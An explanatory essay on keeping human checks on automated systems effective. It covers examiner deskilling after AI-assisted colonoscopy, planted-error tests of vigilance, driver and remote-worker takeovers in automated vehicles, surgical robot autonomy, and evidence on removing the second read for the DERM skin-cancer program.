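The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of quality because patients of doctors with higher rates later develop fewer cancers. Several companies sell AI programs that mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

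In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such a program in late 2021. The program was switched on or off by date, so the doctors still performed many colonoscopies without it. The team compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre after installation. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

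| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with the program on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. For example, Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records do not show. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season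 may have played a part. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. Even with the program on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided before, although that difference could be chance. A change in the patients would lower both later rates, with and without the program, whereas a loss of skill should mainly lower the unaided one. The two later rates differ by only 2.9 points, which could also be chance, so these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

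Budzyń and colleagues raise regression to the mean as a possible explanation. A centre whose rate is high partly by luck will tend to have a lower one next time, and the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it is a weaker explanation for why they fell at all four.

If AI did lower detection, lost skill may not be the reason. Three months is a short time to forget what one has practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the program was off. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy did not change, though there were few of them. If using AI on some days makes doctors less careful on the others, any trial supporting AI in colonoscopy that compared the two kinds of day will have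 exaggerated the program's benefit.

### What the follow-up studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

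| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse once the program was removed. This is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may wear off after doctors stop using the program. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The confidence interval for their change also includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

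The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but their results afterwards, adjusted for patients' characteristics, were no better than before. The last phase was on average 17 months after the first, so one might have expected some improvement from practice alone. But three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so a gain or loss would be hard to detect.

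Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors in Japan for three years as they performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided work, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same. Ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

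*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the group without AI, where the cancer rate was more than double that of the AI group. The letter suggests that the program's marks may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. But the letter usefully points out that a detection rate that counts every small growth can hold steady or rise while doctors miss more large adenomas and cancers.

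The evidence justifies measuring how well examiners perform without AI wherever they use it regularly, but is too weak to predict that their unaided performance will fall, or by how much.

### Planting errors and counting what people catch

An organisation can also plant errors in routine work, as researchers do in experiments, to find out whether its examiners are still attentive. Ghanem (2026) recommends this in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* for people who review AI-written software, along with a record of each reviewer's catch rate over time. Planting errors also makes them less rare. If one in 1,000 of a machine's all-clears is wrong, planting one wrong all-clear in every 100 cases means examiners meet errors about eleven times as often.

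Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Ghanem cites later research in which experts became careless when automation was constantly reliable and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. These views can be reconciled if examiners know that some cases are planted and soon learn which ones, because they can then judge the machine on its real record. Whoever runs the scheme must also make sure that planted results never reach a patient's file and that planted commands cannot run.

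Planted errors need to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because an examiner whose attention has slipped can still catch easy ones. Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the attention checks while sorting photographs for a research data set, even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The best source of planted cases is the machine's own past errors, disguised so that examiners don't recognise them.

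Suppose an examiner has caught 80% of planted errors over a long period, and the laboratory wants to notice if that rate falls to 60%. It plants a batch of errors and raises an alarm if the examiner misses more than a set number. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm at each of the two rates.

| Errors planted | Alarm if the examiner misses | Chance of a false alarm (true rate still 80%) | Chance of noticing the fall (true rate now 60%) |
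|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 12% | 62% |
| 20 | 7 or more | 9% | 75% |
| 30 | 10 or more | 6% | 82% |
| 40 | 13 or more | 4% | 87% |

About 30 planted errors are therefore enough for a reasonable test. If the laboratory has to estimate the starting rate from an earlier batch, it needs about 64 errors in each batch for similar reliability.

An examiner who sees 60 cases a day, with one in 100 planted, will see 30 planted errors in ten weeks. The pathologists in Nashville review about three smears a day, so at one planted smear a week, reaching 30 would take seven months. A small department may have to pool its results, which would show whether the check as a whole is weakening but not who needs help. Even with 30 errors each, a department that tests 20 examiners every quarter should expect about one false alarm a quarter, so an alarm is a reason to plant another batch rather than to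 discipline anybody.

### Scheduled unaided work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An examiner could likewise work through some cases without the machine's output. This gives them practice and provides a record of how well they perform alone.

Nobody has shown how much unaided work is enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, with no apparent loss of skill. Unaided practice probably helps only if people search as carefully as they would if no program existed. Feedback on what they missed may matter more than the number of unaided cases.

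When the machine improves results, working unaided also loses that benefit. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. If they worked unaided in a tenth of cases, they might miss polyps in nearly one more patient per 100 overall. With scans and slides, the examiner can avoid this loss by recording an unaided reading first and then looking at the machine's output before reporting.

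### Workload limits and rotation

Limiting cases per hour is the obvious remedy for reviews that last seconds, but it means examining fewer cases or hiring more people. Ghanem proposes that when volume is high, people should stop approving each action and instead audit a sample of reversible ones more thoroughly. He expects this to catch more errors but presents that as a hypothesis nobody has tested directly.

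Checking a random sample carefully can catch fewer errors than checking every decision quickly. An examiner might have 10,000 seconds to check 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are wrong. At ten seconds each, the examiner can check all of them. At 100 seconds each, the examiner can check only 100, which contain two errors on average, and a catch rate of 80% finds 1.6 of them. The quick check finds fewer only if its catch rate is below 8%. A random sample therefore helps mainly when the quick check catches almost nothing, or when the aim is to measure the machine's error rate. A sample of high-risk decisions can catch many more errors than a random one.

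The case for rotating examiners comes mostly from the old vigilance experiments. If attention fades after half an hour of watching for something rare, changing tasks before then should help. The fall in radiologists' specificity over a single morning also suggests that long sessions do harm. But rotation restores only attention. An examiner who moves from one automated task to another still gets no practice working unaided, and a new arrival may not know the history of the case. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

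### Recording disagreements

If examiners record their judgement before they see the machine's answer, a manager can also check whether those who then change their minds are correcting mistakes or giving up right answers. Suppose examiners disagree with the machine in 8% of cases when they read unaided, but override it in only 1% once they see its answer. Following up the other 7% will show whether the examiners' first judgement or the machine's answer was right.

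Routine paperwork is a poor way to keep examiners attentive. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box marked "reviewed" is even easier to tick without thinking, so the form should require a detail the examiner can get only from the evidence, such as the size of a nodule or the number of files a command would delete.

### What pilots do, and where medicine differs

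Aviation has dealt with these problems for longer than medicine. In the perspective article *Flight rules for clinical AI*, eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight-safety department (Ong, Merle and colleagues) describe how the industry learned that automation could erode pilots' skills. They cite the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilots relied on the automatic throttle to maintain speed, not realising that they had set it up wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

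Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years, where pilots can practise emergencies they may never face in the air. During a flight, pilots record values such as altitude and fuel at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan, which gives them a reason to notice the numbers that recording alone does not. If they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step or switch it off and fly the aircraft themselves.

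Ong and colleagues propose similar rules for doctors: a minimum amount of unaided practice, simulations in which the AI fails, and "surprise breaks" from AI. The British screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly, and some eye surgeons rehearse a rare complication of surgery. Ong and colleagues argue from experience and do not test whether any of these measures would preserve doctors' skills.

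The comparison with pilots fails in several places. A pilot who lands by hand knows within seconds whether it went well, but a radiologist may learn about a missed cancer a year later or never. Pilots can also choose a calm day for practice, whereas a radiologist can't tell in advance which scan is safe to read without help, because that is what the reading is meant to find out. Patients also vary more than aircraft of one type, which are nearly identical. Automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them. Ong and colleagues point out that language models have no comparable limits and can give wrong answers in confident prose without triggering any alarm.

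A flight simulator is an expensive machine, but a hospital can use old cases from its own archive, whose outcomes it now knows, to build a good simulator for reading scans. Examiners can read these old scans without AI, at no risk to patients, and get their results the same day.

Doctors in training need separate arrangements because they have not yet acquired the skill that experienced doctors risk losing. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' use of AI until they are competent without it. In the Norwegian study, though, only the less experienced doctors improved their detection with AI. Restricting AI to train better doctors may therefore mean poorer detection for current patients. A supervisor who checks the trainee's unaided work could reduce that risk.

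### Signs that a check has become a formality

Ghanem argues that a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. This is right if there have been enough cases. With p again as the machine's chance of error and c as the catch rate, the chance of seeing no correct override in n decisions is

(1 − p · c)ⁿ

If a machine is wrong in 2% of cases and an examiner catches 70% of its errors, the chance that the examiner overrides nothing in 500 decisions is less than one in 1,000. Even an examiner who catches only 30% of the errors would override at least one decision 95% of the time. In 50 decisions, however, an examiner who catches 70% would override nothing about half the time.

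A plausible override rate is weak evidence that an examiner is paying attention, because one who overturns 2% of decisions at random could have the same rate. Somebody has to check how many of the overrides were right. Other signs of attentiveness need similar checks.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides despite a known error rate | The examiner approves without examining | Too few cases, or errors that occur only in cases nobody checks |
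| Typical review shorter than the time needed to open the evidence | The examiner reads only the machine's output | Records that leave out part of the examiner's work |
| Far more agreement when the machine's answer is visible | The examiner follows the machine | The machine corrects real mistakes |
| Fewer planted errors caught | Attention or skill is falling | A harder batch of planted errors |
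| The same reason given for nearly every decision | The examiner fills in the form by habit | Cases that really are alike |
| Nobody has tried to stop the machine in a drill | Examiners may be unable to stop it in time | A drill recorded elsewhere |

If several of these signs appear together, the organisation should first find out whether examiners have the time and evidence they need, since training won't help someone who has ten seconds per case. Until the problem is fixed, it should assume that the check catches no errors and ask whether the machine's own error rate is acceptable. Ghanem similarly would not count reviewers who lack the competence, information or time as oversight.

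## When a robot needs a human within seconds

The checks described so far let the case wait. A held blood count stays on hold until a technologist gets to it, and a coding agent's prompt can sit on the screen over lunch. A car keeps moving while somebody works out what is wrong, so the examination has to fit between the call for help and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm. If T is that time, F(T) the chance that a person responds within it, and c the catch rate of people who do respond in time, then the catch rate in the decision rule becomes

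F(T) · c

An examiner who never makes a mistake but needs ten seconds adds nothing when the window is five.

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second. If the driver needs three seconds to take over, the car travels about 83 metres in that time, and hard braking on a dry surface takes roughly another 55 metres.

| Time until the driver acts | Distance at 60 km/h | At 100 km/h | At 130 km/h |
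|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50 m | 83 m | 108 m |
| 7 seconds | 117 m | 194 m | 253 m |
| 20 seconds | 333 m | 556 m | 722 m |

### The driver as fallback

The car industry grades automation on a scale from the engineering association SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may do something else, such as watch a film, but has to take over when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4 the car doesn't rely on a driver to take over.

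Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on this handover. It begins when the car detects a situation it can't handle, sounds the request and perhaps starts to slow down. The driver puts the film aside, looks up, works out what the traffic is doing and decides how to respond. The review defines takeover time as ending with the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press on the brake pedal of more than 10%, and not with putting hands on the wheel. Drivers get their hands back on the wheel about as quickly in hard situations as in easy ones, probably by reflex, so that movement is a poor sign of whether they understand the road.

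Few people drive Level 3 cars. The United Nations rule for them now allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that only a few countries, including Germany, have put it into national law, and that BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes-Benz's technical chief has conceded that its Drive Pilot came too early. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* says the American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Most of what researchers know about takeovers therefore comes from simulators, where reacting slowly can't hurt anyone.

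### How long a takeover takes

A meta-analysis of 129 studies, which Liang and colleagues summarise, found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means for different conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses the same data and notes that each figure is a group average, so it doesn't show how long the slowest individuals took. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, but the drivers were in test vehicles and were presumably watching the road.

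Drivers take control from the car more slowly in busy traffic. In one experiment in the review, younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic, while a phone conversation added less than half a second. One study found that older drivers were slower, but another found no difference. Drivers watching a video took 2.4 seconds to respond to a visual takeover request alone and 1.9 seconds when the car also vibrated.

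The average response time is a poor guide to how much warning to give. In one test, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, and older drivers took 4.3. If the times follow a lognormal curve, which is common for data with a long tail of slow cases, about 5% of the younger drivers and 8% of the older ones would need more than the seven seconds that experiments commonly allow. Nothing in that test was urgent, so some drivers may have taken their time.

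The obvious remedy is for the car to ask earlier. Studies recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended time exceeds the takeover time by six seconds on average. Adding those six seconds to the takeover time gives nearly nine seconds, or 240 metres at 100 km/h. The car may be able to recognise roadworks that far ahead, but not a child who runs out between parked cars, so there it has to brake by itself. Drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them.

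Taking control doesn't end the danger, either. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied recordings of real takeovers from Level 2 systems, where drivers are already supposed to be watching the road. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 33 metres. Part of this is unavoidable, since the gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But a safety test that ends at the driver's first input will often miss the most dangerous moment.

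Drivers who rely on automation for years may also lose some of the skill that a takeover demands, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

### Asking somebody in an office

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so when it needs a person, it sends a request to a remote worker. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that US regulators cleared certain models without a wheel in July 2026. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask what these remote workers do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its remote workers can give a truck information or advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate it.

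Waymo's reply is the most detailed. Its robotaxis send workers simple questions, such as whether the cabin is clean, and harder ones, such as how to get around an obstacle. The worker watches live video from the car's outside cameras and may pick a lane or propose a path, according to Tangermann in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. The car keeps driving itself meanwhile and can reject the proposal. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

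Other companies arrange the request differently. Motional's cars stop and send a description of the situation with a plan, which the worker approves or replaces. The worker receives the plan along with the description, as a pathologist might receive a technologist's interpretation with the slide, but has to decide while passengers wait. May Mobility's workers also approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, so some of its requests are for permission rather than missing information.

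Unlike the other companies, Tesla lets its remote workers drive the car themselves as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph. The low limit makes sense because the connection has a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and more than 8 metres at 100 km/h.

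Markey's office is also worried about delay when workers only give advice, particularly at Waymo, where about half the remote staff are in the Philippines. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The difference is small compared with the time a person needs to look and answer, which Waymo gives as "a matter of seconds". Wherever the worker is, the answer will be based on the street as it was some seconds earlier, so the car has to check it against current conditions.

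The car can check some answers better than others. If a worker proposes a path with a cyclist in it, the sensors will show the cyclist. But a car often requests help because it can't interpret something its sensors do show, and then it has little to check the answer against. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reasonably treats this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after Waymo changed its software, and that regulators are now investigating whether the fix worked.

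### How often people help

All seven companies declined to tell the senator how often remote workers step in, so the closest available measure is staff size. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is one worker for about every 43 vehicles, and an average of about 34 rides an hour per worker.

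One person can't watch 43 cars at once, which supports Waymo's statement that nobody monitors them continuously. But the ratio still allows people to help often. The 70 workers could give about ten answers per ride if each took ten seconds, or nearly two if each took a minute.

Waymo argues that the number of requests would be misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers. That objection is reasonable, but the senator had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan. That figure would avoid the problem, and Waymo withheld it too as a trade secret. Motional disclosed only that unusual fixed obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which could happen whether requests per mile rose or fell. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*,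 thinks the companies keep quiet because the numbers would show how limited the cars are. The numbers might equally show that the human help rarely matters. Outsiders can't calculate what the human check contributes until the companies publish these numbers, along with how often the advice was right.

### Stopping to buy time

If no one answers or the connection fails, the companies' cars are built to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping. Aurora's trucks leave the motorway. Motional's cars stop and wait, and the company may send someone to help. Under the United Nations rule, a Level 3 car must also stop itself if its driver ignores a takeover request, though it normally may not begin to do so until ten seconds after the request.

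A safe stop is therefore a machine fallback that gives people minutes instead of seconds to step in. In that time, a remote worker can study the scene or a technician can drive out. The stop has to work without any human help because it exists for the moments when help is late, so it should get at least as much testing as the people who respond.

A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing or beside a burning building is in more danger than if it had kept going. Waymo has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph until it is out of the lane, which takes about 17 seconds if it has to travel 15 metres. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

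A stationary car can also endanger people outside it. Robotaxis have got in the way of fire engines and ambulances, and *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to prevent this.

Pulling over can do harm if the car's software is wrong about what happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over and dragged her about six metres. It would have hurt her less if it had stayed where it was. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a worker has confirmed it, so they too depend on correctly detecting what is under and around them.

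Many robots can also stop at once. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked for confirmation before crossing, and the company said afterwards that a backlog of requests had delayed answers and added to the congestion. If 600 cars ask at once, 70 workers are free and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last car waits about three minutes, probably in the middle of a junction. A staffing level that is ample on an ordinary day may therefore be too low when every car meets the same problem.

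### A surgeon beside the robot

Surgical robots move far more slowly than cars, but the distances that matter are also smaller. An instrument moving at one centimetre a second travels three centimetres during a three-second takeover. To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon has to tell apart a duct and an artery that are usually less than three centimetres apart.

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy for medical robots, in the journal *Science Robotics*.

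| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 1 | Guides or restrains the tool | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task, watches and can interrupt |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan, then supervises |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
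| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most robots in hospitals are at the bottom of this scale, so the surgeon has nothing to take over. AquaBeam, which ranks higher, removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following an outline the surgeon has drawn on an ultrasound image. The jet runs only while the surgeon holds down a foot pedal, so it also stops if the surgeon faints or walks away. In a Level 3 car, by contrast, the driver's inattention has no effect until the car signals for help. The surgeon is also already watching the operation, unlike a driver who must first put aside a film, but still needs time to notice an error.

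Stopping a surgical robot doesn't always make the patient safe. If the robot has just cut an artery, the patient keeps bleeding, and somebody has to close the vessel at once. The supervisor therefore needs to be able to finish the operation by hand, with staff and instruments ready in the room. A remote worker who can only suggest a path would be of little use.

The most advanced experiment of 2025 left this part out. At Johns Hopkins University, Kim, Krieger and colleagues trained a system called SRT-H on recordings of people operating on pig gallbladders. One model chooses the next step from camera images and outputs it in words, and a second turns the words into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the first model issues a correction. The robot then clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders it had not seen before, completing all 17 steps on each without human help. It also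 coped when the researchers changed its starting position or stained the tissue with a dye that looked like blood.

The organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The test also covered only one stage of the operation. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%. STAR, an earlier robot from the same university, stitched the intestines of live pigs in work published in 2022, but a person chose among the plans it generated.

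Nobody intervened in the SRT-H trials, so they don't show how quickly a surgeon can take over or how often a surgeon catches an error. To measure both, a trial would need the robot to reach occasionally for the wrong structure, on tissue where a mistake does no harm, while a surgeon who doesn't know when this will happen tries to stop the robot before its blades close.

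## Removing the human check from cases the machine calls safe

A dermatologist has up to 48 hours to check one of DERM's discharges, which is enough time for a proper look. The difficulty is that nearly all the cases are harmless. A hospital that drops the check saves a consultant's time on every case, but it also sends home the few patients with cancer whom DERM wrongly cleared and the consultant would have kept. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many such patients there are, and English hospitals have now counted them more than once.

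### What the second read found

Thomas and colleagues studied two hospitals, University Hospitals Birmingham and West Suffolk. At both, a photographer or healthcare assistant photographed each patient's lesions with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. The same person set aside lesions that DERM isn't meant to assess, such as open sores, lesions under hair or tattoos, and anything on the palms or soles. DERM proposed a discharge only if it had assessed all of the patient's lesions and classified them all as benign.

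The second readers were consultants working with Skin Analytics. If one of them overturned a discharge, a hospital dermatologist reviewed the case from the photographs and could still discharge the patient, so only some overturned discharges led to a biopsy.

In April 2022 the company replaced version A of the program with version B, which was meant to clear more harmless lesions without missing more cancers. The table shows the sums of the counts that Thomas and colleagues give for the two hospitals.

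| | Version A (July 2021 to April 2022) | Version B (April to October 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed by DERM | 6,154 | about 4,770 |
| Proposed discharges | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Overturned by the second reader | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Of these, discharged by a hospital dermatologist | 206 | 270 |
| Cancers found among the overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

Under version A, the second read was worth having. It found 12 cancers in patients whom the program would have sent home, at a cost of 130 second reads and 49 hospital reviews for each. About 2.1% of the overturned cases were cancers. (The paper's discussion gives 1.2%, which is the rate for West Suffolk alone, where one overturned case in 81 was a cancer.)

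Under version B, the dermatologists did more work and found no cancer. The second read also removed much of the program's benefit, cutting the share of assessed patients discharged at that stage from the 37% version B would have discharged to 22%. Hospital dermatologists later agreed with the program in more than a third of the cases the second readers had overturned. The second readers may have been cautious partly because they had only the smartphone pictures.

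A second reader can also catch conditions other than cancer. While version B was in use, DERM labelled 123 lesions benign that turned out to be pre-cancers, atypical moles or similar conditions that the pathway was supposed to refer. These include actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that occasionally turns into cancer. Most of these patients would probably have come to little harm from a delay, but the 734 overturned discharges should not all be counted as mistakes by the second reader.

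### The dispute over version B

Thomas and colleagues concluded that the results justified dropping the second read for low-risk lesions. Two of the people who drafted the paper, Dan Mullarkey and Dilraj Kalsi, work for Skin Analytics, which sells the program and collected the data, so independent figures would be useful. The second readers don't seem to have been lenient, though, since they overturned two in every five discharges.

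In their *Commentary* on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) objected mainly that DERM had not assessed about a quarter of the 14,500 patients and that the paper didn't break down the reasons. If staff had kept ambiguous cases away from DERM, its results would look better than they should.

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, listed the reasons the program did not assess some lesions. The most common were that the lesion was too large for the lens (786 cases), was open or ulcerated (693), or lay under hair, tattoos or scars (588). Another 498 had network or image problems. All these cases went to a dermatologist. This answers the objection fairly well, because a program that never assesses ulcerated lesions can't wrongly clear one. However, the results apply only to the lesions the program accepts.

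The second objection, that the later data may be incomplete, is harder to dismiss. At Birmingham, recorded skin cancers fell from 15.9% of referrals under version A to 8.0% under version B, and in West Suffolk they fell from 15.5% to 9.6%. A new version of a program doesn't change how many patients have cancer. Anderson and colleagues inferred that many cancers were missing from the later data, probably because patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

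They also believed that the study had counted these waiting patients as benign. Thomas and colleagues replied that it had counted them as not discharged, and that its accuracy figures included only lesions with a final diagnosis. But they accepted that delayed results explained the fall, and that longer follow-up might reveal more missed cancers.

Under version A, 0.77% of the proposed discharges turned out to be cancers. At that rate, version B's 1,783 proposed discharges would have contained about 14. Recorded cancers had fallen by nearly half, so suppose that half of the 14 were still waiting for a result. About seven should then appear in the data, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 1,000.

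Version B therefore probably did clear fewer cancers than version A. But the calculation assumes that delays affected all cancers equally. A patient whose lesion looks harmless to both the program and the hospital may well wait longer for a biopsy than one with an obvious melanoma, so most of the missing results could belong to patients whose cancers the program cleared. Also, a count of zero, even a complete one, does not show that the true rate is zero.

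No patient discharged after an assessment by either version of the program had come back to the same service with a cancer in the same lesion. This is further evidence in the program's favour, and it is reassuring about fast-growing cancers. It is less reassuring about basal cell carcinoma, the most common and least dangerous skin cancer, which can grow for many months before anyone worries about it. The search would also miss patients who moved away or went to another hospital.

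### A count by outsiders

A dermatology department in Greater Manchester later did its own count and found four cancers among biopsied lesions that DERM had called benign. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there, over three months from November 2024. Human reviewers looked at 311 lesions for which the program had given a diagnosis. They discharged 231 and sent 80 for an appointment, 35 of which led to a biopsy. The four cancers were one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

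That is one cancer for every 78 reviews, a higher rate than the second read achieved under version A. The reviewers also overturned a smaller share of discharges (26%), so there were only 20 extra appointments for each cancer found. Both ratios are imprecise because they are based on four cancers. But a hospital that had dropped the check because of the earlier count of zero would have sent these four people home.

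Earnshaw and colleagues count three more cancers among those that autonomous use might miss. The program had labelled these lesions actinic keratosis, and one was an invasive melanoma. That label keeps the patient in the pathway, so the second read made no difference to these three. The separate risk in these cases is that a hospital might treat "pre-cancer" as a reason to wait, which would delay care for the melanoma.

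The study's sensitivity figures, 95.3% for the program and 88.5% for dermatologists, cover only biopsied lesions. Nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that the reviewers discharged, so the figures leave out any cancers that both the program and the reviewer missed. The dermatologists' 88.5% is also based on the first diagnosis they wrote on the form, although they had been suspicious enough of every one of these lesions to have it removed or sampled.

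### What NICE decided

NICE published its guidance on DERM in May 2025. Its *Committee discussion* includes an estimate, from the outside group that assessed the evidence, that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, adding a professional's review could raise this to around 98%. Of every 100 cancers, DERM would miss five, and the reviewer would find about three of those.

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 urgent referrals a year, DERM can assess three-quarters of them, and 6% of those patients have cancer, which is the national share NICE quotes for urgent referrals. DERM would assess 450 patients with cancer. By this estimate, it would miss about 22 of them on its own and nine with a review, so the review would find 13 or 14 more each year.

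Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that the second read at a hospital of that size takes up about 900 dermatologist appointments and costs about £60,000. Each additional cancer found would then require about 67 appointments and £4,400. These figures are shaky because the cost estimate comes from a company that would like hospitals to drop the second read, and because the 6% cancer rate may leave out many basal cell carcinomas. At Birmingham and West Suffolk, where the count included them, 12.6% of referrals were cancers. At that rate, the review would find about twice as many cancers, and each would need half as many appointments and cost half as much.

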